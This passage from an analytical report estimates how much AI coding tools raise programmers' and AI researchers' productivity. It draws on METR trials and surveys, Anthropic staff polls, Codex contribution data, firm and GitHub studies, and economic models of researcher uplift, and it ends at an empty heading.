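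The ordering of the three measures assumes that people know which tasks AI helps with and choose their work accordingly. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, derive this ordering for someone who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks to get the most value from it. The developers in the first trial did not meet that condition, because they thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. Someone who makes that mistake may move towards tasks where AI slows them down, and the gain in value could then be smaller than even the gain on old tasks.

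Broad categories of work can also hide the switch. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimated that Anthropic's Claude raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They found that people regularly use Claude for about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and that it cuts the time for the requests they studied by 80%, a fivefold speed-up. Together these figures give a gain of 0.11 × ln 5, or about 17% to 18%. METR objects that the fivefold speed-up applies to the particular requests people bring to Claude. A category such as "prepare reports and memos" contains many other jobs that AI may barely speed up. If people switch enough between jobs within each category, AI could greatly speed up the observed requests while hardly changing the value of the work.

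### What technical workers report

METR tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The sample included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and PhD students, and 48 founders and managers. METR asked them one question about speed and three about value. Two of the value questions were how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

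The median speed gain was 3x, and the median value gain was between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the question. Task substitution would make the value gain smaller than the speed gain, as it was here, and the gap is about the same size as the one in the second row of the table above. METR had expected a wider gap.

But METR worded two of the value questions so that the answer to one should be roughly the inverse of the answer to the other, and the responses were meaningfully inconsistent. People seem to find these questions hard, and a median of 2x could easily have been 1.4x with different wording.

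Respondents also put their value gain at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and expected 2.5x in March 2027. The survey covered different people doing different work from the first trial, so 1.3x may have been right for some of them. But it is close to the speedup that developers in that trial believed they were getting at the time, when AI was in fact slowing them down. That is the only date at which METR measured both belief and performance.

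METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group it examined. They may have been more accurate because they knew about the first trial, or they may have put too much weight on it. They may also do different work, or find it harder to move to tasks where AI helps most. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

METR also examined seven people who had reported a value gain of 10x or more on at least two questions. It reviewed published work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others made claims that did not fit METR's sense of what agents can do. One seemed to have agents producing an impressive amount of work, although METR thought the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value. The remaining two had given too little information to judge. Because these answers were extreme, the check is little help in judging answers of 1.5x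 or 2x.

The sample may also lean towards people with strong views about AI. METR found many respondents through its staff's professional networks and social media, and only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. This suggests people believe the tools matter, but METR considers it weak evidence. The answers varied widely, and some people offered more than their whole estimated salary. Most of the benefit of an employee's faster work also goes to the employer.

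### Anthropic's staff surveys

Staff at AI companies are the most relevant people for the claim about AI research, and Anthropic has surveyed its own several times. The blog post *Anthropic Employees Use Claude for 60% of Work, Report 50% Productivity Gain* (2026) summarises an internal study, which found that staff used Claude in 60% of their work and estimated that it made them 50% more productive. They also said that 27% of their AI-assisted work would not have happened without AI.

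If those three numbers all count the same units of work, roughly 16% of the staff's work (27% of 60%) was new work that AI had made possible. Excluding that work would lower the gain from 1.5x to about 1.26x. If the staff were right about the 50%, the gain in value would be between 1.26x and 1.5x, depending on how useful the new work was.

Later answers rose to about 4x in the first half of 2026. By October, staff using the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. The Indian Express describes 12x as an average, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes it as the top of the range.

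These figures came from informal surveys. Anthropic surveyed fewer than 20 people for each of the system cards it published with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and polled 130 people on Slack for Mythos. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a review for which Anthropic shared internal data, cites the October figure, which also comes from Slack polls. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain is not the same as the whole company's.

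METR (2026) had already criticised the earlier surveys in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It concluded that the staff survey offered little evidence about how much risk automated research posed. METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarse questions, and said it had struggled to get accurate answers to similar questions itself.

The wording of the questions may explain a good part of the rise. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff estimate how long their current tasks would have taken without AI. That measures the gain on new tasks, which is the highest of the three measures. In the example of the engineer who writes documents and code, when that gain rises from 4x to 12x, the gain in value rises from 2.65x to 4.8x, and the gain on old tasks rises only from 1.75x to 1.92x.

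Repeating the same question at the same company cancels out a constant bias, but not all exaggeration, as defenders of such polls often claim. The exaggeration from task substitution grows as AI improves, because people take on more and more work that they would never have done by hand. The polls are decent evidence that staff find each new model more useful than the last, but they cannot show that its usefulness tripled.

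Records of what employees produced are a useful check on their impressions. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Hiring more productive people therefore can't explain the rise. But the finding doesn't show how much AI contributed, because people may adopt a tool just when they have a lot of work that suits it. The quantity of output is also a poor guide to its value here. The Decoder, reporting on the roughly eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's engineers ship, calls the real productivity gain unclear.

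### The engineers who build Codex

OpenAI develops its coding agent Codex in public, so outsiders can study its engineers' work without interviewing or surveying them. Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes accepted into Codex between April 2025 and June 2026, focusing on 41 core contributors. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer who knew the code would need to make each change without AI. It then took the median estimate for each change and added up the estimated hours for each contributor on each day.

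A day's output that would take more than 24 hours by hand is beyond any human engineer, however hard-working. The share of such days rose from under 1% in the third quarter of 2025 to about 8% in the second quarter of 2026:

| Quarter | Contributor-days | 12 hours or more | 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, second (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| 2025, third | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| 2025, fourth | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
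| 2026, first | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| 2026, second (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

For someone working eight hours, 12 hours of output is a speed gain of 1.5x, and 24 hours is 3x. By this measure, the contributors reached 1.5x on a quarter of their days in spring 2026. They may have reached it on other days too, because engineers also attend meetings, review other people's code and work on private projects, none of which Epoch AI could count.

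Epoch AI calls its estimates an upper bound on the time that AI saved, because the engineers would not have written all this code by hand without AI. They would have built less, or built it more simply, but the estimates count all the time it would have taken to reproduce what they did build by hand. The estimates therefore measure the gain on the work that engineers did with AI, including work they would not otherwise have done.

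The measurement is also noisy. The three AI models ranked the changes by size in largely the same order, but for a typical change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. METR had tested a similar method against human estimates and found it accurate to within a factor of two to three. But METR used full transcripts of the work, while Epoch AI had only the finished changes and their descriptions, so METR's test doesn't establish how accurate Epoch AI's figures are. An error of that size could change whether the estimates for many days are above or below 24 hours.

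The trend is more convincing than the level, because the same judges scored every quarter by the same method. The jump came in early 2026, which fits METR's view that AI was helping developers more by then than a year earlier. But nobody knows what these engineers would have achieved without AI, and some of the change could come from different contributors, larger projects or changes in how they divide their work.

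### The range that the evidence allows

The trials and surveys differ much more on the size of the gain than on its growth. In METR's trials, developers using AI worked at 0.84x their speed without it in early 2025, and those who returned in late 2025 worked at 1.22x, a rise of about 45%. In its survey, the reported gain in value rose from 1.3x in March 2025 to 2x in March 2026, or about 54%. The intervals are wide enough that this similarity could be partly luck, and METR considers its second trial very weak evidence for the size of the increase. Still, both sources suggest that the tools became considerably more useful in about a year.

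The trial results are a plausible lower bound on the speedup in early 2026. The two groups had average speedups of 1.04x and 1.22x, which are probably too low because some people and tasks were missing from the trial. The survey's figure of 2x for the value of a person's work is a plausible upper bound for a typical technical worker. If respondents overestimated as much as the developers in the first trial did, correcting for this would lower the survey's range from 1.4x–2x to 0.9x–1.3x. Nobody knows whether that correction still applies, because it comes from 16 people who were using much weaker tools.

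In early 2026, AI probably multiplied the value of an experienced programmer's work by between 1.1 and 2. The speedup was larger, perhaps 3x or more, on tasks that people chose because they had AI. Individuals surely differed a lot, and heavy users at AI companies were probably above the middle of the range.

The range for late 2026 is wider. The models have improved, output at Anthropic has grown and the gains reported in its polls have tripled since the first half of the year, but METR's trials do not cover these tools. A value gain well above 2x would not be surprising for people who mostly write code. The 12x from the Slack polls is weaker evidence of that gain, because it probably measures the gain on new tasks and people have answered this kind of question badly before.

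*AI 2027* expected algorithmic progress to be 1.5 times as fast by early 2026. Because a laboratory usually gains less speed than its individual researchers do, that would have required individual gains clearly above 1.5x, in the upper half of the range. Gains that large are consistent with the surveys, but in the trials they appear only at the most favourable end of one confidence interval. Anyone who believes the early 2026 figure therefore has to assume larger gains among the developers and tasks that METR's second trial missed.

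## Productivity gains in companies and in the history of software

A fifty percent rise in researchers' output within a year would far exceed ordinary economic growth. Economists usually track labour productivity, the inflation-adjusted value of what people produce per hour of work. The latest official figure, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, is a 2.1% rise in US businesses outside farming in the year to the third quarter of 2026. At 2% a year, productivity takes about 20 years to rise by half.

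Productivity is growing at a normal rate. An earlier release, the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), puts average growth at 2.1% a year since 1947 and 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports an average of 2.2% since the end of 2019. The 3.6% in its headline is one quarter's growth expressed as a yearly rate, and quarterly figures vary widely. In the business sector including farms, for example, productivity fell at a yearly rate of 1.0% in the first quarter of 2025 and rose at 5.2% in the third.

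All these figures measure how much work people get done, so the fair comparison is with how much research a laboratory gets done in a week. Comparing 2% with the yearly improvement in algorithms would mean little, because algorithms improve severalfold a year anyway.

National productivity figures can't refute the claim either, because AI research is a tiny part of the economy. If programmers did 2% of all work and AI made them all 50% more productive, national productivity would rise by about 1%, which is half a year's ordinary growth and easy to miss. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI could improve at the narrow skills needed to find better algorithms without improving much at the broad skills that most jobs require. AI laboratories could then speed up a great deal while the rest of the economy hardly changed.

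### Brooks's tenfold bar

Earlier gains in programming are a more relevant comparison. The best-known argument for modest expectations is "No Silver Bullet" (1986) by Fred Brooks, a computer scientist who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system. Brooks predicted that no single advance in technology or management would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade.

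Brooks divided the difficulty of software into two parts. Essential difficulty is the work of deciding exactly what a program should do and how its parts should fit together. Accidental difficulty comes from the tools, such as a clumsy programming language or a slow computer. Earlier breakthroughs had mostly removed accidental difficulty, and Brooks thought too little remained for another gain of that size. By Amdahl's law, removing all the accidental difficulty would make programmers ten times as productive only if it took up at least nine tenths of their work. Brooks did not believe it took up that much.

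A 1.5x gain requires only a third of the work to be accidental, so Brooks's argument is a weaker objection to the fifty percent claim than it may seem. It is a much stronger objection to a long series of such gains from the same source, because two in a row would require 56% of the work to be accidental, and six in a row would require 91%.

Brooks also considered the AI of the 1980s and doubted that it would help much, because he thought the hard part of programming was deciding what to write. Today's agents do some of this, since they choose designs as well as code them. But somebody still has to know what the program is for, which in research means knowing which questions are worth an experiment.

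As a yearly rate, Brooks's bar is lower than it sounds. Ten times in ten years is 26% a year.

| Yearly growth | Source of the rate | Time to rise by half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | US businesses, 2007–2019 | 27 years |
| 2.1% | US businesses since 1947 | 20 years |
| 26% | Brooks's bar | 21 months |
| 50% | The AI claim, if the whole gain takes one year | 12 months |

The last row depends on the starting date. Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier counts the help from all AI newer than 2024. If it took two years to rise from 1 to 1.5, productivity would have grown 22% a year, slightly slower than Brooks's bar. That growth would be exceptional, but it would have lasted two years rather than ten.

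A long-run measure of programmers' productivity would be a better basis for comparison than Brooks's judgement, but none is generally accepted, because software has no stable unit of output. The number of lines of code needed for a job depends on the programming language, and one program can be worth more than a thousand others.

### What most firms have noticed

About nine in ten of the more than 5,000 executives surveyed in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov and colleagues, 2026) reported no effect from AI on their firms' productivity so far. The consulting firm McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

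These surveys are weak evidence about AI research because most of the firms don't make software, and executives can't easily detect a gain of one or two percent. Profits are also a poor measure of productivity, since competition can force firms to pass savings on to customers. Records of what programmers produced are more useful than either.

### A company that asked for a doubling

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that colleagues can inspect before it is merged into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026, using 196,212 pull requests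 and the logs of their AI tools.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Merged pull requests per engineer rose to 2.31 times their earlier level. He and colleagues mostly count pull requests written rather than merged, since merging also depends on reviewers. Pull requests written per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase.

Some of the rise might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues made each developer their own control. Developers began using AI in different months. For each one, the method compares output before and after the start, then subtracts the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI did not change. In simplified form, the preferred version is

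log y = (developer's usual level) + (month's effect) + b·Adopted + c·log(1 + U)

Here y is the number of pull requests a developer makes in a month, Adopted is 1 in months when the developer uses AI and 0 otherwise, and U is the number of AI-written lines the developer had accumulated by the previous month. The month effect accounts for anything that changed for the whole company at once. He and colleagues estimated b at 0.11, which means pull requests rose about 12% when a developer started using AI, and c at 0.025. At April 2026 usage, the two terms add up to 0.38, or 1.46 times as many pull requests.

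The direction of this result is more certain than its size. A version with no month effects gives 1.72x. Two other methods, which compare users only with developers who have not started yet, give average gains of 1.14x and 1.18x, and the second is not statistically significant. He and colleagues think these methods wrongly attribute much of the steep rise in early 2026 to month effects. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so a busy period could have caused heavy use instead of the other way round.

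Gaming the public target, for instance by splitting one change into several to raise the count, does not explain the data well. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of new features per developer grew slightly faster than the number of pull requests. Developers were active on about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. Bug fixes grew fastest, at 2.6x, but He and colleagues cannot tell how many repaired faults that AI had introduced. Their checks rule out the crudest ways of gaming the target but do not show how valuable the extra code was.

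Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the true effect might be zero. The smaller gain in older repositories fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed down developers working on large, mature projects.

### From code to shipped software

The company's records end when someone merges a change. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work past that point, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers share and manage code. They combined the developers' public activity with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tool. They matched each new user of a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people had AI tools.

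They studied three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code while the developer types. Interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents take a task and work on it alone. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by about 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total gain to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%. The gain shrank at each later stage:

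| What the developers produced | Output with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Comparing 180% more commits with 30% more releases slightly overstates how much of the gain is lost before release. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, explains that the release figure leaves out autonomous agents because they cannot release software directly. Without those agents, the gain in commits was 140%. For interactive agents alone, lines of code rose 741%, pull requests 65% and releases 20%. Each release may also contain more than before, in which case the number of releases understates the gain.

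Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with fresh human effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human attention. Take a single stage in which the two inputs start with equal weight:

output = (½·code^(−3) + ½·effort^(−3))^(−1/3)

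An elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of −3. If human effort stays the same, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. This example assumes equal weights, but an elasticity below 1 caps the gain with any weights.

The ceiling on output rises when people put more effort into the later stage. In the same example, output can reach 1.5 times its old level if code is unlimited and human effort at that stage rises by 19%. A team that spends less time writing code might well be able to supply the extra effort.

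### Where the gain is lost

The clearest bottleneck is review. At the company that wanted a doubling, pull requests rose 3.1x while the number of reviewers rose 1.5x, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers later reversed, but that measure doesn't capture slow damage such as code that nobody understands. Part of the company's gain therefore came from checking less, or at least from letting AI do the checking.

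The evidence is less clear on whether AI-written changes also spend longer in review. At this company, they took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than other changes of the same size by the same author in the same month. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from all five agents it covers were merged faster on average than those from humans. This may be because developers give agents simpler jobs, which the company comparison partly corrects for. Pull requests from four of the five agents also drew more comments on average than those from humans, so the faster merging did not mean that reviewers ignored the work.

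Testing takes time even when nobody is reading the code. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Brooks's rule of thumb for large projects was to schedule a third of the time for planning, a sixth for coding and half for testing. On that schedule, instant coding would make the project only 1.2 times as fast. Agents now write and run many tests, so the rule is out of date as a forecast. But a test only checks that a program does what the tester intended. Finding out whether people want the program takes further rounds of trial and change, and Demirer and colleagues think human effort still limits that work.

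Coordination is harder to measure. A team of 10 people contains 45 pairs who may need to agree on something, and a team of 20 contains 190. If everyone produces changes twice as fast, plans and interfaces also go out of date sooner. Eastwood reports that Demirer's first advice to companies is to make teams smaller. A team of five has only 10 pairs, so if AI lets five people do the work of 10, it reduces the need to coordinate.

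The last loss is in demand, because more new software did not lead to more use. Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps rose in most of these markets from 2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. A growing share of new apps did not reach even a modest number of users. Either the extra apps were poor or users had not found them yet, and the data do not show which. The data also exclude software that companies build for their own use, which is most of what an AI laboratory writes for research.

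### Why gains can arrive late

Economists have seen weak early results from important technologies before. In 1987, Robert Solow pointed out that heavy spending on computers had done little to raise measured productivity. The usual explanation is that a new technology raises productivity only after firms reorganise around it. Research cited by He and colleagues found that computer spending from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only where firms also changed their workflows, taught new skills and let more employees make decisions.

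In "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), the economic historian Paul David argued that factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor, because they kept the old shafts, belts and floor plan. The large gains came decades later, after factories gave machines their own motors and arranged the machines in the order of the work.

Something similar happened over a much shorter period at the company that asked for a doubling. Output barely changed when the target was announced. Developers' output was 1.51 times its former level three months after they started using AI, 1.55 times after six months and 1.99 times after nine. Meanwhile, managers went back to writing code, and the company rebuilt its review process around automated reviewers.

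But learning and reorganisation may not explain all of that delay. In the formula above, each doubling of a developer's accumulated AI-written code adds about 1.7% to output, which is too little to explain the jump between the sixth and ninth months. Many developers started in mid-2025, so their ninth month came in spring 2026, after two new generations of Claude had come out. Better models may have caused much of the late gain. He and colleagues could not separate the effects. When they tested a fictitious model release dated August 2025, it seemed to raise output as much as the real ones.

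If gains are delayed because companies need to reorganise, present results understate what today's AI can do, and gains will continue even if models stop improving. If they are delayed because models need to get better, further gains depend on that improvement. Delay can explain almost any disappointing result, so the argument is persuasive only when someone can name the change under way and say roughly when it should raise productivity.

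### Whether AI laboratories are different

AI laboratories can avoid some of the losses that other companies suffer. Research code needs no customers, so flat app downloads don't matter to it. It also needs less polish, since a program for one experiment may only need to run once. Its useful output is a result that colleagues trust, which probably takes more work than a merged pull request but less than a public release.

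Laboratories also get new models before anyone else, and their staff are unusually skilled at using them. He and his colleagues regard their company as close to a best case, because it has no limit on AI spending and many new projects. They treat its gain as an upper bound for ordinary firms, but a laboratory could gain more. A young company with few customers for its internal tools can also reorganise quickly, for example by moving people from writing code to checking results. As the worked example showed, a small increase in human effort at a late stage can allow a large gain.

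Other bottlenecks remain, including laboratories' need to review code. A mistake in an experiment can be worse than one in an app, because the experiment may produce a believable wrong answer and no user will complain. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) provides some direct evidence on review, from the code repositories of 179 prominent AI developers and 45 larger organisations with notable AI projects. By the end of the period studied, 17% of pull requests contained traceable AI-written code. For these pull requests, the typical share that received a formal human review was 8.1 percentage points lower than for others.

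That gap disappears when every contributor has equal weight, which suggests that a few very productive people account for it. Among "fleet operators", apparently the paper's term for people who direct many agents at once, the share fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on all kinds of changes. So AI developers seem to be handling the extra code much as the other company did, by having humans look at less of it. Laboratories may treat their most valuable research code differently, and these repositories probably contain little of it.

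Laboratories have to coordinate too, because many researchers change the same training code and share the same large runs. They also wait for experiments, which other software firms rarely have to do on this scale. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if AI can do only some parts of research, adding AI labour without adding human labour brings diminishing benefits.

For the interactive agents Demirer studied, a 1.65x gain in pull requests became a 1.2x gain in releases, so about 36% of the gain remained on a log scale. By a rough calculation, a laboratory that kept the same share between its code changes and its research results would need about 3 times as many code changes to get 1.5 times the results. If it avoided half of the loss, it would need only about 1.8 times as many. The company that asked for a doubling had reached between 1.46x and 2.09x by April 2026, depending on how much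 of the rise AI caused. A laboratory could therefore plausibly have reached 1.5x in research output by then, but only if it lost much less of its coding gain than the developers on GitHub did.

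## From more code to more research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day as they did before coding agents arrived. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged.

Anthropic says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. The count also includes files that other software generated automatically. If Claude wrote 80% of eight times the old amount, the remaining 20% is still 1.6 times the old amount, although engineers now write very little by hand. Anthropic explains that this remainder includes the automatically generated files and some of Claude's code that its system fails to recognise.

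### The square root of eight

In July 2026, METR researcher Thomas Kwa estimated the researcher uplift implied by the eightfold rise. The conclusions are his own, and some of his colleagues disagree with them.

His first model is the Cobb-Douglas formula from the earlier comparison with Amdahl's law. In full, it is

Y = q_n^β · q_o^(1−β)

Here Y is the value of the research, q_n is the amount of code, q_o is the amount of everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues, and β is coding's share of the time before AI. Kwa assumes that AI speeds up only the coding. In this model, people who divide their time well keep the same split even when AI speeds up coding, so q_o stays the same while q_n grows eightfold. Researcher uplift is then 8^β, or √8 ≈ 2.83 if they spend half their time on code.

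The result depends heavily on β. A share of 30% gives 1.87x, and a share of 60% gives 3.48x. Kwa uses 50% throughout. If the eightfold rise is real, a researcher uplift of 1.5x requires only that researchers spent about 20% of their time on code.

### Why the answer stays near 2.8

Cobb-Douglas fixes the elasticity of substitution between code and other work at exactly 1. Kwa therefore also tries a more general formula, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, which allows any elasticity σ:

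Y = [β·q_n^ρ + (1−β)·q_o^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

When σ is below 1, code and other work are complements, like left and right shoes, and extra code is worth little without more of the rest. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and a researcher can make up for less thinking with more code. If people divide their time in the best way before and after AI, researcher uplift is

U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1))

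where g is the coding uplift, the gain in code per hour of coding. Anthropic has published only the total rise in code, M, which also depends on how many hours people spend coding. The two are related by

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Take σ = 2 and β = ½. The first equation becomes U = (g + 1)/2, and the second becomes M = 2g²/(g + 1). Setting M to 8 gives g = 4.83 and U = 2.91. Researchers would be writing code 4.8 times as fast and spending 83% of their time on it, up from 50%. Kwa's results for other elasticities are:

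| Elasticity σ | Coding uplift needed for 8x code | Share of time now spent on code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | impossible | – | – |
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 0.7 | 12.5x | 32% | 2.80x |
| 1 | 8.0x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 1.5 | 5.7x | 70% | 2.86x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

Researcher uplift barely changes because two effects nearly cancel. If code and other work are complements, researchers move time away from coding, so they must have become more than eight times as fast at it to produce eight times the code. That raises the estimate, but each extra piece of code is worth less, which lowers it. If they are substitutes, both effects run the other way. For values of σ near 1, Kwa derives

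change in ln U ≈ β(1−β)·[(ln M)²/2 − ln M]·(σ−1)

The term in square brackets is zero when ln M = 2, which means M = e², or about 7.39. At M = 8 it is only 0.08.

The number 8 happens to be close to e², and the estimate would be less stable for other increases in code. If output had risen 20-fold, the same formulas would give estimates from 3.4x at σ = 0.5 to 6.0x at σ = 2. If the true rise in useful code were 2.5-fold, they would give 1.7x to 1.5x over the same range of σ.

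Kwa also uses the table to argue that the elasticity σ is at least 0.5, because he doubts that coding at Anthropic is more than 23 times as fast or takes up less than 17% of people's time. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff, using an AI model to estimate how long each job would have taken without AI. The estimated speed gains ranged from about 1.5x to 13x across the seven people. Those figures cover only work done with the agent, at a different organisation and with the models of January 2026. If Anthropic's coding uplift were in the same range, σ would be about 0.7 or higher.

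The study of 100,000 GitHub developers estimated a much lower elasticity, 0.25, though this was between code and the human effort at later stages of software production. In Kwa's model, an elasticity of 0.25 would require coding to be about 270 times as fast and to take up 1.5% of researchers' time, which is implausible. So either code is a much better substitute for other work in research than in ordinary software, or Anthropic's staff produce more code than their research can use. Kwa's model excludes the second possibility by assuming that people divide their time well.

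### When AI helps less with the code that matters

AI probably speeds up throwaway scripts more than code that a large training run depends on. In his third model, Kwa therefore separates low-stakes from high-stakes code. He assumes the two are hard to substitute for each other, with an elasticity of 0.5, and that high-stakes code gets a third of the speed-up in log terms. If low-stakes code becomes 27 times as fast to write, high-stakes code becomes 3 times as fast. Code as a whole still takes half the time.

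Suppose researchers used to divide their coding time equally between low-stakes and high-stakes code. To produce eight times as many lines, they must write low-stakes code 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast. About three quarters of the lines are then low-stakes, so the code is worth only 6.2 times as much as before. The square root of 6.2 is 2.49.

| Low-stakes share of coding time before AI | Speed-up, low-stakes | Speed-up, high-stakes | Researcher uplift, as published | Researcher uplift, matching weights |
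|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4x | 2.1x | 2.33x | 2.76x |
| 70% | 13.8x | 2.4x | 2.39x | 2.62x |
| 50% | 22.6x | 2.8x | 2.49x | 2.49x |
| 30% | 44.9x | 3.6x | 2.66x | 2.40x |

Kwa considers shares outside this range implausible, so his estimate is 2.33x to 2.66x. The last column corrects an apparent slip in his formula. The formula gives low-stakes code a weight equal to its share of coding time, but researchers who valued code that way would have divided their time differently, except when the shares are equal. Weights that match the assumed shares give 2.40x to 2.76x, so the slip reverses the pattern down the column but barely changes the conclusion. Kwa mentions that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person did.

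### How much of the new code is real

All these estimates assume that a line of code in 2026 does as much as a line in 2024. METR's trial of early 2025 provides some evidence on this. Ten of its developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and their changes were 1.83 times as long when they could use it (95% interval 1.22 to 2.57). If the extra length adds nothing, Anthropic's useful output rose by a factor of 8/1.83, or about 4.4. Kwa's third model then gives a researcher uplift of 1.84x to 2.08x, or 1.92x to 2.06x with matching weights. The simple square-root rule gives 2.09x, with a range of 1.76x to 2.56x across the 95% interval.

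Kwa doubts that wordiness explains more than a factor of two, because most of the increase came after late 2025. AI already wrote most of the code by then, but output per person was only 2.5 times its old level. It rose to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. The newer models do not seem much wordier than the older ones, so wordiness should not account for much of the later rise. This is a good argument if wordiness inflates output by a constant factor. But as Kwa concedes, researchers who produce too much code to read may stop noticing that it is bloated, and then wordiness would grow along with output.

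Concise code can also have little value. At METR, people have used AI to build a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on each other, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. Kwa suggests that such code may be more than 20 times as fast to produce but only 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code. If people choose sensibly, it must have some value. When AI makes a job 25 times as fast, an hour spent on it replaces 25 hours of manual work, so the job is worth doing only if its value is at least a twenty-fifth of what those 25 hours would normally produce.

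Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, guessed that engineers become less than twice as productive even when AI writes 90% of their code, because so much of that code has very low value. One reader replied that engineers at good companies remain responsible for the quality of whatever they merge. That addresses sloppy code, but engineers can also merge a well-made tool that nobody needs. Anthropic, however, reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought this work would have taken a person four years. Those fixes were valuable, but more reliable software does not necessarily lead to better training algorithms.

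Nate Rush, who co-wrote METR's first trial, thinks Kwa puts too much weight on a single number. In a comment that Kwa reproduces, Rush supposes that AI code is 1.5 times as long as necessary and that about half of the rest has very little value. Under those assumptions, the eightfold rise shrinks to around 2.5-fold, and researcher uplift to about 1.6x.

The GitHub study suggests that even this could be too generous. Interactive agents raised its developers' lines of code about as much as at Anthropic, but raised their pull requests only 1.65-fold. The square-root rule gives an uplift of 2.9x if we count lines but 1.28x if we count pull requests. The second figure may be too low, because a pull request can contain more than it used to, but what we count clearly matters more here than whether we use Cobb-Douglas or CES.

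The table applies the Cobb-Douglas formula to each version of the rise in code, with different shares of time spent on code before AI:

| Rise in useful code | 30% coding | 40% coding | 50% coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8x, every line counts | 1.87x | 2.30x | 2.83x |
| 4.4x, corrected for length | 1.56x | 1.80x | 2.09x |
| 2.5x, Rush's example | 1.32x | 1.44x | 1.58x |
| 1.65x, as with GitHub pull requests | 1.16x | 1.22x | 1.28x |

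Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably give Anthropic's researchers an uplift above 2x, with 2.5x as a reasonable central estimate. The evidence for 1.5x is considerably stronger than the evidence for 2x. If coding was half of the work, the line count would have to overstate the rise in useful code by a factor of more than 3.6 for researcher uplift to fall below 1.5x. If coding was 30% of the work, a factor of about 2.1 would be enough.

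### Who writes the code, and why

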